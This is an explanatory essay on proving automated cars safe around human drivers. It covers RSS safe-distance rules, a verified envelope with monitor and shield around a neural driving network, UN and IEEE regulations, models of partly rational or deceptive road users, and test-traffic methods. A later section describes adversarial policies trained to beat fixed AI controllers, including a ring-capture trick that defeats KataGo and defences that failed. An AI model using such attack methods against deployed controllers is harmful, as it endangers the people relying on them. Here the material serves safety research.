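The assumption about the other driver matters less here than the assumption about the rear car's own brakes. Good brakes that the manufacturer can vouch for would shorten the required gap by 19 metres, while allowing for a harder-braking car ahead lengthens it by five. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the example of a front car that stops instantly to show that, without any limit on the front car's braking, the rear car must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which makes normal traffic impossible.

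If the gap is 43.2 metres and the front car actually brakes at 10 m/s², the gap is five metres too short in the worst case, and the rear car hits the stationary front car at about 6.3 metres per second, or 23 km/h. This worst case assumes the rear car accelerates during its response time. If it held its speed instead, it would need 60 metres to stop and would have 63.2, so there would be no crash.

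To prove safety, RSS combines the distance with a rule for what the rear car must do when the gap gets too small. For the first ρ seconds, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a. It must then brake at b_r or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The gap was safe before this period, and the formula ensures that no collision happens during it. The same argument applies to each later dangerous moment, and therefore to the whole journey. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that the lengthwise part of RSS is safe and optimal.

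With several cars nearby, the controller calculates the highest acceleration that each one allows and uses the lowest of these limits. Considering each car separately needs a justification, because the worst-case analysis of air traffic showed that three aircraft can be in danger even when each pair is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the rules so that their demands never conflict. For example, the rules don't require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, because it may have to brake for the car in front at the same moment.

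Limits on assumed sideways acceleration let a car pass oncoming traffic on a country road. Suppose each driver may drift towards the other at up to 0.2 metres per second squared for half a second and must then correct at 0.8 or more. Each car moves only about 3 centimetres sideways, so a gap of 1.5 metres is more than enough. However, the safety guarantee no longer covers an oncoming driver who falls asleep and swerves.

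### Blameless cars can still crash

RSS therefore aims to prove that an automated car never causes an accident, though it can still be in one. If every driver follows the rules, there are no collisions, a result that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call utopia. On a real road, where some people break the rules, the theorem shows that if the automated car is in a collision, somebody else broke a rule first.

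A car that is never at fault under RSS can still be in more crashes than a careful human driver. With the numbers above, RSS permits a front car to brake at 8 metres per second squared at any time. If a human driver follows 25 metres behind at the same 20 metres per second, takes one second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, he needs a gap of 28.3 metres to avoid a collision. He therefore hits the front car, and RSS assigns the fault to him. A controller that often brakes hard without need could be hit from behind repeatedly without ever being at fault.

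Alhuraish and colleagues measured cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars. At the median speeds they found, the same RSS parameters give a safe gap of 18 metres, more than twice the median gap that drivers left. Many ordinary cut-ins therefore count as dangerous situations under RSS.

In RSS, who must respond depends on which safe distance was lost last. Before the cut-in, the cars were too close lengthwise but safely apart sideways. The sideways distance then became unsafe, so the driver who is moving across should stop moving sideways. If he carries on, the car behind must take evasive action if it can avoid the crash without breaking its obligations to anyone else. It plans this manoeuvre by predicting that he will continue as he is, rather than by assuming the worst case. By then the strong guarantee no longer holds, and robotaxis meet this situation routinely.

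Fault still matters to courts and insurers, and assigning it gives manufacturers a reason to fix what they control. But passengers care mainly about total risk, which includes ε(π). A manufacturer that reports only that its cars were not at fault in any crash leaves out the part of the risk most likely to change when other people adapt to its cars.

### A proved envelope around a neural network

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, connected limits of this kind to a neural network that drives a car on a simulated highway, in a case study for the ABZ 2025 conference. They modeled the traffic as a program that combines decisions with continuous motion, and proved it safe in KeYmaera X, which checks each logical step of the proof.

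The proof covers two cars in a single straight lane, for journeys of any length. The other car may change its acceleration at any time to any value within its physical limits, but it may not reverse or exceed the speed limit. The ego car makes a new decision at least every T seconds, and its braking strength may vary as long as it never falls below a guaranteed minimum. The model includes no probabilities, so the guarantee is worst-case.

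If the ego car is behind, at position x_e, and the other car is at x_o, the starting condition is

x_e + v_e²/(2b_e) + L < x_o + v_o²/(2b_o),

where b_e is the ego car's guaranteed braking, b_o is the other car's hardest braking and L is the length of a car. In words, if both braked now, the ego car would stop before touching the other. After that it may choose any acceleration that would still let it stop in time if it had to wait T seconds for its next decision. Otherwise it must brake. Prebet and colleagues proved that no collision can follow.

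They also proved a version in which the ego car is in front and avoids being hit by accelerating away. RSS doesn't require this because accelerating could bring the ego car into conflict with a car further ahead. That conflict can arise in real traffic, but a proof with only two cars doesn't cover it.

All of this concerns an envelope of permitted actions, and the network still has to stay within it. The network outputs three scores, for braking, holding its speed and accelerating, and the car does whichever scores highest. A tool called ModelPlex turns the proved envelope into a formula that relates the positions and speeds to these scores. Engineers can use the formula in three ways:

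- A monitor checks each action during the drive and brakes if the formula rejects it.
- A shield removes the unsafe actions, and the car takes the network's favourite among the rest.
- A verifier checks before the drive that the network never picks a forbidden action in any state the proof covers.

The first network had no crashes in 1,000 simulator runs, according to conference slides by Prebet and colleagues. The verifier then took 3.6 hours to find 14,917 regions of states in which the network chose an action outside the envelope. The researchers started the ordinary simulator from examples in these regions and produced 538 crashes, all of which braking would have prevented.

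In 1,000 other tests, the front car made an emergency stop and the ego car had only its guaranteed minimum braking. Both conditions are within the model's limits. The network crashed in 996 tests on its own, but never with either the monitor or the shield. In normal traffic, the monitor lowered the simulator's driving score from 17.63 to 16.72, while the shield left it unchanged.

The main reason for the crashes was the simulated traffic. Its drivers follow a model that other researchers designed for studying congestion, and they hardly ever brake hard, so the network learned to drive among drivers who don't make emergency stops. The frequency of hard braking in training affected the network a great deal, but it doesn't appear in the proof.

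A second, smaller network, trained with front cars that had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at each decision, had no crashes in 1,000 emergency-braking runs. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions, which led to 4,852 crashes in the ordinary simulator. Neither network passed verification by itself, although KeYmaera X proved the envelope safe.

The simulator also differed from the written specification. With its default settings, a command to brake lowered the car's target speed, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second would speed up if its target dropped from 20 to 15. The researchers changed this setting before training their own networks. Some simulated cars went faster or slower than the model allows, so the researchers had to loosen the shield's speed check to keep it working.

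In 181 of the second network's crashes, the ego car would have crashed even if it had braked at once, which the theorem rules out. The simulator's coarse time steps caused this contradiction. With finer steps, the braking car no longer crashed, but the network still did in almost all of these cases. A crash in simulation can therefore come from the controller, the permitted set or numerical error in the simulator, and engineers have to find out which before they change anything.

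### What standards and regulations assume

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues criticized ISO 26262, the main automotive safety standard, for covering broken hardware and software bugs but not bad driving decisions. A car with no faults can still pull out in front of a truck. Later rules address such decisions and differ mainly in how precisely they specify what other road users might do.

The IEEE 2846-2022 standard is the closest to a list of permitted behaviour. For a set of common driving scenarios, it lists the kinds of reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model must make assumptions about, such as how hard the car ahead may brake, but it leaves the numbers to the manufacturer. The list should stay valid, because cars will always brake and change lanes. The numbers are more likely to become wrong. Maximum braking depends mostly on tyres and brakes, but the shortest gap at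 which people cut in depends on what they think of the car behind.

UN Regulation 157, which countries adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping on motorways, does contain numbers. It says that the system must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For a slower car that cuts in and keeps its speed, the system must avoid a crash if the time to collision at that moment exceeds

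v_rel / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v_rel is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula corresponds to a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 metres per second squared. If the car cutting in is 10 metres per second slower, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres.

For a car at 60 km/h and another cutting in at 24 km/h, RSS with the earlier parameters would require a gap of 47.2 metres. Most of the difference from the regulation comes from the assumed braking. RSS assumes that the car cutting in may brake hard straight after the cut-in, and that the car behind can be relied on to brake at only 4 metres per second squared. The regulation marks the point beyond which a crash counts as preventable, which is a much weaker requirement than being ready for what the other car does next.

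This formula is fixed, but the share of cut-ins it covers may change if drivers get used to automated cars. If people start to cut in at 10 metres where they used to leave 15, more cut-ins will fall below the threshold, and the regulation doesn't require the car to avoid a crash in those cases. The clause also leaves out drivers who enter the lane faster than the car behind, as the typical driver cutting in front of a Waymo car did.

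The drafts of the newest international rules rely more on safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case than on tests with a pass mark, according to session reports in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as number 185 in the UN series. The forum also adopted a parallel global technical regulation.

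The regulation requires automated systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which summarizes the draft, notes that the manufacturer must also describe the other road users its system will meet. The manufacturer presents and defends its own assumptions about how they behave, instead of using a fixed limit.

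Using a careful human driver as the standard has a weakness if people treat automated cars differently. If pedestrians step out in front of a robotaxi twice as often as in front of a human driver, a robotaxi that handles each of these moments exactly as well as a careful human will hit twice as many people. The regulation's wording leaves room to argue about whether a manufacturer must show that its car is as skilled as a human driver or as safe as one.

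The new global regulation requires monitoring and reporting after the cars go on sale, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), so an assumption about other drivers can be checked against what they do later. Regulation 157's cut-in formula has no such check.

The UN rules also deal with the freezing robot. A car can hardly join a busy motorway without inconveniencing someone. The rules forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes guidance clarifying that normal interaction, such as joining from a ramp, is allowed even where it may technically require something of other road users.

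National and regional rules are moving in the same direction. The European Commission's regulation for fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to document that the system poses no unreasonable risk to other road users in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime. Covering the whole lifetime helps because a list of scenarios drawn up before the cars were common may omit those that the cars themselves create. China's delegate told the UN working group in January 2026 that the country's own regulation builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions. The American road safety agency, NHTSA (2026), asked for public comments on the same draft to help decide the government's position and possible domestic rules.

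Much of what the UN rules mean in practice will depend on a guidance document that officials were still revising in September 2026, at a session listed by GlobalAutoRegs. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA calls the regulations the beginning of an evolving framework and expects them to need refinement.

### Who should choose the limits

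Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these limits, since they determine what each driver may expect of everyone else. One manufacturer might assume that cars ahead brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared and have its car follow at 43.2 metres, while another builds cars that brake at 10 metres per second squared. Each can have a correct proof based on its own assumptions, but the first manufacturer's car can still run into the second's at 23 km/h. The no-collision theorem for a whole road applies only if every car uses compatible limits, and manufacturers choosing alone have no reason to arrive at them.

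*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in a formal logic of obligation and permission, treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts. Engineers can calculate that a cautious setting takes up five more metres of road per car, but deciding whether the extra safety is worth the longer queue also requires a value judgement.

The case for leaving the choice to engineers is that good limits depend on details that a law can't keep up with. The right response time depends on the sensors, and safe braking depends on tyres, rain and ice. The draft UN guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) tends to favour this approach. It asks manufacturers to explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver, allowing for national differences, and doesn't treat any single approach as better.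 A British proposal summarised in the same document mentions comparing the system with a reference driver or judging its behaviour directly.

Manufacturers have a stake in which behaviours other road users are assumed to be capable of. Assuming a smaller set allows shorter gaps and quicker journeys, but people outside the car bear part of the added risk. An approval authority can object to a manufacturer's assumptions, but without shared numerical limits it must judge each argument separately, and two authorities may well judge the same argument differently.

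Engineers could instead record how hard people brake and set the limit at a level that almost nobody exceeds. This seems neutral, but the important events are very rare. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take one fatal accident per million hours of driving as the human rate and aim for one per billion. They calculate that testing for this directly would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Even a billion hours with no fatal accident would be weak evidence, because a car that causes one per billion hours on average has a 37% chance of achieving that.

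The same paper argues that simulation doesn't avoid this problem, because a simulator that predicts accident rates very accurately for one controller may leave out how people react to a rare, odd manoeuvre by another controller.

Recorded behaviour can also be common but unacceptable. If most drivers cut in at under 10 metres, a limit based on the data would require automated cars to prepare for this by leaving larger gaps. If the larger gaps attracted more cut-ins, the next set of data would justify even larger gaps. A limit based on traffic law would avoid this spiral but would exclude some behaviour that happens every day.

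The argument for having regulators set the limits is strongest for those that cars must share, such as maximum braking, because incompatible choices can cause crashes between vehicles that each have a valid safety proof. Regulators could also set the highest acceptable ε, the chance that another road user leaves the permitted set. Only data from traffic around the current controller can show whether a car meets that figure. Manufacturers would have to record every time another driver exceeds the limits, including the many times when nobody gets hurt, and start a new count after each update that noticeably changes how the car drives.

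## Agents that are partly rational or that learn

A permitted behaviour set does not separate likely moves from unlikely ones, so the proof must allow for a driver who blocks a merging car with nothing to gain by it. Real drivers mostly want to arrive soon and undamaged, and a model of these goals assigns much higher probability to some permitted moves than to others. Such a model lies between random noise, which does not depend on what the car does, and the opponent in a worst-case game, who wants only to make the car fail. Designers can use it to justify manoeuvres that a worst-case analysis forbids, but the proof then depends on describing the driver's goals correctly.

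### Planning around the other driver's reply

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, give the car a reward function R_R and the human driver a reward function R_H. Each function scores how well an outcome suits its owner. If x is the current state and u_R is the car's plan for the next few moments, the driver's predicted reply is

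u_H*(x, u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x, u_R, u_H).

The car then picks the plan with the highest R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R)). Game theorists call this a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game. The order of moves is the same as in the worst-case game, but the follower pursues her own interests instead of trying to make the car fail.

A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind her, while the leader-follower planner merges ahead of her and relies on her to brake. The optimisation also produced less obvious tactics that nobody had programmed, such as backing up slightly at an intersection to get a human driver to go first. The user study suggested that these actions do have the intended effect on people.

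The formula gives the driver more information than she has, because she chooses u_H already knowing u_R, which includes the car's actions over the next few moments. Li, Oyler and colleagues point out this simplification in *Game Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions*, and it resembles the fault Tang and colleagues found in forecasts conditioned on a car's whole future path. A bigger problem for safety is that the formula predicts only one reply, u_H*. A plan that is safe only if she brakes leaves no margin in case she is looking at her phone and doesn't.

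### How much β matters

The usual remedy is to make the reply random while keeping it related to what she wants. In the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, the probability of action u is

P(u | x) = exp(βQ(x, u)) / Σ exp(βQ(x, u′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions u′ she could take. Q(x, u) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action u now and chooses well afterwards. The number β sets how closely she follows her interests. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she almost always takes the best action.

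Suppose a car starts to merge in front of a driver who can either yield or keep going. Yielding costs her a little time, so Q = −1. Keeping going risks a crash, so Q = −3. The formula becomes

P(yield) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β)).

If she keeps going, the car aborts the merge nine times in ten and otherwise hits her. The computed collision risk is therefore one tenth of the probability that she keeps going.

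| β | Chance that she yields | Computed risk per merge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 in 20 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 1 in 22 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 1 in 84 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 1 in 220,000 |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 1 in 2 × 10¹⁸ |

Engineers can't distinguish between the last two rows using ordinary data. If they watch 100 merges and every driver yields, the probability of that record is practically 100% at β = 20 and 99.5% at β = 5, yet the computed risks differ by a factor of about ten trillion. Neither risk figure allows for inattention. If one driver in a thousand doesn't notice the car and keeps going, those drivers alone add a risk of 1 in 10,000, over twenty times the whole risk at β = 5. The exponential formula extrapolates from common choices to rare ones, and data on common choices can't show that the extrapolation is right.

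Level-k reasoning describes imperfect rationality as a limited depth of thought. A level-0 driver follows a simple rule without working out what others will do. A level-1 driver makes the best response to level-0 drivers, and a level-2 driver does the same for level-1 drivers. If level-0 drivers carry on regardless, a level-1 driver expects the merging car to carry on, so she yields. A level-2 driver expects it to give way, so she keeps going. In a simulated forced merge in Li (2021), *Game-Theoretic and Set-Based Methods for Safe Autonomous Vehicles on Shared Roads*, the automated car merges ahead of a level-1 vehicle and behind a level-2 one. Reasoning more deeply makes a driver less accommodating here, which a single rationality scale like β does not capture.

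### Estimating β during the encounter

A low β can describe an erratic person, but it can also mean that the engineers have her goals wrong. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, adopt the second reading and call β "model confidence". Their robot stores a probability for each of several values of β and updates it after every action it observes:

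new probability of β ∝ P(observed action | β) × old probability of β.

In the merging example, suppose the car starts with equal probabilities for β = 0.1, 1 and 20. It expects the driver to yield with probability 81%, which gives a risk of 1.9%. If she keeps going once, β = 20 is practically ruled out, and the probability of β = 0.1 rises to 79%. The car's estimate of the probability that she yields next time drops to 62% and the risk doubles to 3.8%, so one surprise is enough to make the car more careful. But at a merge the first surprise may be the collision itself, so the method works best when people give frequent small clues, as a pedestrian does with every step.

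Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. In one setting, the walkers had to walk around a coffee spill that the quadcopter's model did not include. With β fixed at 10, the quadcopter predicted a straight path with high confidence and flew close to them. With β updated at each step, it almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than with either of the two fixed values tested. When the walkers headed for a destination missing from the model, all methods kept similar distances, but updating β saved several seconds.

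Fisac and colleagues assume that the person does not react to the robot, which they consider plausible for small indoor drones. This assumption makes replaying recorded walks a fair test of the method, but it fails in most driving. Their planner accepts a path if the estimated probability of collision is at most 1%, but the estimate uses only the most dangerous moment on the path. If ten moments each carried an independent 1% risk, the total risk would be 9.6%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to catch growing risks.

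### Keeping every action that is likely enough

Another way to hedge is to use the probabilities only to sort actions into likely and unlikely ones. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) keep every action whose probability is at least a threshold δ and treat them all as equally possible. The robot avoids everywhere the person could reach through these actions. Errors in the probabilities matter only if they move an action across the threshold.

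In the paper's example, the robot's model contains two possible destinations, but the person walks straight between them to a third that isn't in the model. An ordinary Bayesian forecast splits the probability between the two known destinations and gives too little to the middle, which leads to a collision. The threshold method keeps "straight ahead" as a possible move because it is fairly likely under both destinations.

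Their framework also calculates how long the robot may take to identify what a person is doing. In one example, the robot starts out 90% sure that a pedestrian is moving erratically, when she is walking straight. It takes between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90% sure that she is walking straight, depending on how informative her steps are. The slowest case is a steady drift of 15 degrees, the least typical behaviour that still counts as likely. A cautious planner has to guard against both possibilities until 11.2 seconds have passed. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) also studies how fast a robot can learn the right model. These limits apply only to the robot's beliefs about the person, not to how fast she can change her mind about the robot.

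*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun et al., 2021) extends the idea to drivers who react. Its monitor estimates β and whether the human is acting as leader or follower. It discards human trajectories whose probability is 0.001 or less, finds the range of acceleration and turning in those that remain, and solves a worst-case game within that range. If the driver stops fitting the model, β falls and all trajectories become similarly likely, so the range widens towards everything the vehicle can do.

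They simulated 20 roundabout merges for each kind of driver:

| Monitor | Driver | Collisions | Time steps with the safety controller in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full worst case | Follows the model | 0% | 23.3% |
| Role and β | Follows the model | 0% | 4.7% |
| Full worst case | Distracted | 0% | 42.1% |
| Role and β | Distracted | 0% | 41.7% |
| Role only | Distracted | 25% | 11.3% |

In the last row, the monitor relies entirely on its model. It intervenes rarely, and a quarter of the encounters end in a crash. A version that estimated β but assumed that drivers ignore the car had no collisions with a driver who follows the model, but it intervened about as often as the full worst-case version.

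A threshold on each trajectory does not limit the total probability of the discarded trajectories. Fifty discarded trajectories with a probability of 0.0009 each add up to 4.5%. Tian and colleagues cover some of the discarded trajectories because they guard against the whole range between the extremes of the kept ones. The probability of those still outside the range belongs in ε(π), the chance that somebody leaves the permitted set, as defined earlier. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (Christie and Losey, 2025) also starts from a worst-case game but lets the designer tune how conservative the robot is, so ε(π) still has to be estimated.

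### People who hide what they are

All these methods narrow the permitted set as the robot learns, so a hostile person could first teach it something false. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes this possibility in the worst-case game by adding the robot's beliefs to the state. In its main example, someone crosses the road either on foot, at up to 2 metres per second, or on a Segway, at up to 8. When the robot's estimated probability that the person is on a Segway falls below 20%, it stops guarding against Segway speeds until the probability rises again. The opponent in the game chooses movements for their effect on the robot's beliefs as well as on the distance between the two agents.

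In one simulated encounter that follows the solution, the human alternates between moving like a pedestrian and like a Segway rider to keep the car unsure of the human's type. The car turns left, which draws the human into a movement that reveals the human is the slower type, and then the car passes safely on the other side.

The researchers' proof depends on an assumption they call the inference hypothesis. Whatever the person does next, the robot must already assign a probability of at least 20% to some type of person who could do it. They tested the method with and without this condition, in 1,000 trials each. In a version small enough to solve accurately on a grid, the car had no failures when the condition held and took 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 seconds for a car that always guards against both types. When the person could also act like a type to which the car assigned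 only 5%, it failed in 3.3% of trials, while the always-cautious car still had no failures.

The full version has 18 coordinates and needs neural networks. Against an adversary restricted by the inference hypothesis, 5.7% of trials failed, compared with 36.4% without the restriction. The always-cautious car failed in only 8.1% of the unrestricted trials, but it made little progress and crashed or ran out of time in 84% of them.

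*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) adds a statistical guarantee to these networks. A classifier predicts where the robot's inference will be reliable, and the filter takes control only of encounters that start there. Of 20,000 simulated encounters, 107 failed, which certifies a safety level of 99.21%, compared with 97.34% without the classifier. In 101 of the 107 failures, the inference went wrong even though the classifier had predicted it would be reliable. In a separate test, the classifier rejected about 4.7% of starting points. In those cases, the car needs a more cautious backup or a human driver.

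*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) makes the permitted set depend on the robot's own plan, so that the robot can use its influence on the human. A robot arm and a simulated human arm reach for objects on a table, and the human often switches to another object if the robot seems to want the same one. Over 1,000 trials, the robot finished in 1.9 seconds on average, compared with 2.6 for a fully worst-case controller. It collided in 1.9% of trials, compared with 1.4% for the worst-case controller, a difference that could be due to chance. The results show how a robot can use influence where it exists, but the researchers programmed the human's tendency to switch, so the trials don't measure how readily people give way to robots.

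Each of these guarantees depends on something that people do:

| Method | What it promises | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fisac and colleagues | Estimated collision risk of at most 1% at each moment of the plan | The person ignores the robot, and the predicted probabilities are right |
| Bansal and colleagues | The person stays inside the predicted region | She takes only actions that are likely given her true goal, and the robot also rates all of those as likely |
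| Tian and colleagues | The robot can avoid a collision | The driver's acceleration and turning stay inside the kept range |
| Hu and colleagues | The robot reaches its target safely | The inference hypothesis holds, and the solution of the game is exact |
| Hu | 99.21% of encounters are safe, with 99.999% confidence | The opponent's policy is the one simulated, and the filter does not change how encounters unfold |

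The condition in the last row is hard to meet around people, because they can react to the changes a safety filter makes to the car's driving. Hu notes this and describes the guarantee as covering one fixed opponent rather than every permitted one.

### People who learn what the car will do

The same driver can become more dangerous without becoming less rational. In the merging example, keeping going had Q = −3 because the driver feared a crash. After several encounters in which the car backs off, she may value keeping going at −0.5 while yielding still costs −1. Then

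P(yield) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.5β)).

In the later encounters, she yields only 38% of the time at β = 1 and hardly ever at β = 20. A β of 20 made her look extremely safe in the first encounters, but the risk is now 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 2 × 10¹⁸. Estimating β faster would not fix this, because her reward has changed.

Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, observed this kind of learning in a driving simulator. Thirty people each encountered three versions of a merging car, 20 times in a row per version. One version yielded predictably, another yielded unpredictably, and the third switched between the two styles depending on its recent success and its estimate of the driver's beliefs. Over repeated encounters with the predictable car, participants got further along the lane because they learned that they did not have to let it in. The switching car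 held drivers back about as well as the unpredictable one. The median trust rating was 5 out of 7 for the predictable car, 3 for the switching car and 2 for the unpredictable one.

The paper also reports that a predictable, assertive car did no better than the one that yielded, and concludes that a car's influence comes from being unpredictable. That result comes from simulated drivers, which the researchers programmed to turn aggressive whenever they stayed sure of the car's intentions for a while. No human participant met a predictable, assertive car, and real drivers might well give way to one. The study also measured progress along the lane instead of crashes, so it shows that people exploit a yielding car, but not that they make it less safe.

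A limit on how fast people learn would be useful in a proof. If the chance of yielding starts at 99% and can fall by at most one percentage point per encounter, it is still at least 89% after ten encounters, and the risk in the merging example is at most 1.1%. The certificate would be valid for ten encounters and then need renewing. The simulated drivers of Mun and colleagues learn at a limited rate, since their belief about the car moves a quarter of the way towards the latest evidence at each step, but the researchers chose that fraction themselves. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) instead estimates people's learning rules from recordings in which they learn. However, an estimate of typical learning doesn't establish a limit that nobody exceeds, and one driver could teach the trick to many others in a single conversation.

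### Opponents trained to beat one controller

Computers can practise against a fixed controller far more than any driver could. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) used simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play, training against other learning robots of the same kind. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it alone, using less than 3% of the runner's training time. The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the original blocker.

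The blocker made the runner lose its balance without ever standing up. It fell to the ground and lay in odd positions. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won nearly every game. Seeing the blocker was therefore causing the falls, since its body was hardly in the way. Retraining the runner protected it against this blocker, but the researchers repeated the attack and found another blocker that could beat it.

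The runner was not an expert player, so a much stronger player might have withstood the attack. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The trained attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won mainly by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger KataGo failed to detect. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned this strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

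Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tried three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* Training KataGo on positions from the known attack stopped the original attacker, but a new attacker won 91% of games. After the attacker and defender had trained in turn for several rounds, a new attacker still won 81% of games. A program with a different type of neural network lost 78% of its games. Each defence made attacks harder to find or made them require more resources, but none removed the weakness.

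Strong play against familiar opponents did not reveal these weaknesses because it measures average performance. Let J(π, g) be the probability that controller π succeeds against opponent g. Self-play raises the average of J over the opponents met in training, while a worst-case guarantee depends on the minimum of J over every permitted g. The average over a thousand opponents can be 99.9% even if J = 0 for one of them. Self-play is also unlikely to produce that opponent. For example, a blocker that lies on the floor loses to most runners, so training discards it long before it meets the runner it can beat.

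Opponents trained for safety tests can miss the worst case in the same way. In the 18-coordinate tests by Hu and colleagues, the always-cautious car failed in 22.3% of trials when the adversary had to obey the inference hypothesis, but in only 8.1% when it was unrestricted. An unrestricted adversary can do everything a restricted one can, so the true worst-case failure rate must be at least 22.3%. The adversary had trained against a different car, and it missed attacks on this one that the restriction happened to produce. Hu expects less aggressive opponents to cause no more failures than the trained one. That is reasonable for most drivers, but the fallen blocker shows that an opponent can look harmless and still be the most damaging.

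These results apply only partly to traffic. The attackers wanted to win and had millions of practice steps against a frozen copy of their opponent, whereas few drivers want a crash and each meets a given car only occasionally. However, thousands of robotaxis may run identical software, so a trick that works on one works on all of them. Drivers and pedestrians who want the right of way can also gain it without causing a crash.

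### Traffic built for testing

Reactive models are also useful for building test traffic because simulated drivers with goals, unlike replayed recordings, can respond to a new controller. The simulator by Li and colleagues fills a three-lane highway with up to 30 level-k drivers. Each driver observes only whether nearby cars are close, at a normal distance or far, and whether they are approaching. It then chooses among seven actions, such as braking hard or changing lanes, to avoid collisions, maintain a good speed, keep its distance and save effort. Reinforcement learning trains the level-1 policy in level-0 traffic, and then the level-2 policy in level-1 traffic. All drivers decide at the same moment, so none of them knows the automated car's plan in advance.

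Engineers can then run two controllers in the same traffic and count how often each gets too close to another car. Li compares a game-based controller with one that follows a decision tree, and the test traffic includes a mix of 10% level-0, 60% level-1 and 30% level-2 drivers. A different mix could change the counts, or even which controller gets too close less often. The simulated drivers also ignore the car directly behind them, on the assumption that it will behave rationally, so the simulator can't show how people would react to an automated car that follows them too closely.

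Ordinary simulated traffic produces few crashes, just as ordinary roads do. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues train the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at well-chosen moments, then correct the result for having done so. Training uses only the moments that matter for safety and cuts out the long uneventful stretches between them. If P is the probability of a run in normal traffic and Q its probability in the test traffic, the correction is

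crash rate = average over test runs of (1 if there is a crash, otherwise 0) × P/Q.

Suppose that in normal traffic one encounter in 1,000 includes a dangerous cut-in, and 1% of those end in a crash. The crash rate is then 1 in 100,000. If half of all encounters in the test traffic include a dangerous cut-in, one encounter in 200 ends in a crash. Weighting each crash by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 gives the same estimate of 1 in 100,000, but crashes appear 500 times as often. Feng and colleagues report that their method speeds up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. They used it on a real automated car, which drove on highway and urban test tracks among simulated vehicles.

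The correction removes the bias caused by the artificial aggression, but it can't remove errors in P, which comes from recordings of normal driving. If people cut in twice as often in front of this car, the true crash rate in the example is 1 in 50,000, but the test still gives 1 in 100,000. More test runs would make that estimate more precise without correcting it. There is some evidence from real roads that drivers treat automated cars differently, so P has to come from traffic around the car under test, or around one that people treat the same way.

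Training runs have since used far more simulated traffic. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a driving policy by self-play over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, without any recordings of human driving. The policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation and also did well when tested among recorded human drivers. These results don't establish that it would be safe around an agent trained to make it fail. Go programs had even more lopsided records before researchers trained attackers that beat them.

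### When a test finds nothing

If a controller has no failures in N independent test runs, its true failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. By this rule of three, a thousand clean runs give a limit of 0.3%. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that automated cars would need 275 million miles without a fatality to match human drivers, which corresponds to a limit of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. For small N, the limit is slightly lower than 3/N. Tian and colleagues' tests included 20 collision-free merges with a distracted driver, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%.

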